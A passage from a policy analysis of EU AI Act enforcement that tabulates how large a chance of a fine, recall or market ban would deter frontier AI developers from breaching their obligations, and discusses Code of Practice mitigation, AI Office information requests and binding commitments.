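The threshold changes a good deal with what happens after the Commission finds a breach:

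| What a breach would cost | Total | Probability needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | $600 million | Above 25% |
| Maximum fine, then having to comply anyway | $750 million | Above 20% |
| Half the maximum fine | $300 million | Above 50% |
| A tenth of the maximum fine | $60 million | Never enough |
| Maximum fine, plus $1 billion lost during a ban from the EU market | $1.6 billion | Above about 9% |
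| One penalty of $1 million, the most California can impose per violation | $1 million | Never enough |

A ban can therefore deter more than a fine, which makes Regnier's remark about recalls more significant than it may sound. But the Commission would also hurt European customers by withdrawing a popular model. Developers know this and may reasonably think a recall is much less likely than a fine.

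The fine is also the weakest deterrent for smaller frontier developers, including those that depend most on releasing quickly. A developer with a turnover of $5 billion faces a maximum fine of $150 million, which only equals the cost of complying, so even the certainty of being fined would not give it a financial reason to comply. Christoph estimates the maximum for Alphabet at over €9 billion. If compliance cost Alphabet the same $150 million, a chance below 2% of receiving the maximum fine would be enough to give it a financial reason to comply.

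The Commission's promise to treat Code commitments as a mitigating factor gives companies a reason to sign, but it could also weaken deterrence. If the Commission cut the $600 million fine by a third, to $400 million, a signatory would have to face a 37.5% chance of being fined, rather than 25%, to be deterred from breaking its duties. The Commission can avoid this by reducing fines only for commitments that the company has kept, and its guidelines do refer to commitments that a provider has "implemented".

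Nobody can yet estimate the probability of a fine with any confidence. Under the DSA, almost two years passed between the opening of the case against X and the fine, even though the breaches were easier to see than a skipped evaluation. Developers may conclude that one omission is unlikely to cost them 3% of their turnover. The AI Office can raise their estimate without fining anyone, by evaluating models itself and catching omissions early. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, notes that a provider that refuses an information request risks a fine for that alone, so the AI Office can punish a refusal before it has proved anything about a model's safety.

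The Commission can also use measures other than fines. If it finds a serious systemic risk, the provider can offer commitments in a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often settle cases by promising to change their behaviour. For a non-signatory, binding commitments would turn a voluntary alternative to the Code into a rule that the provider could no longer revise on its own.
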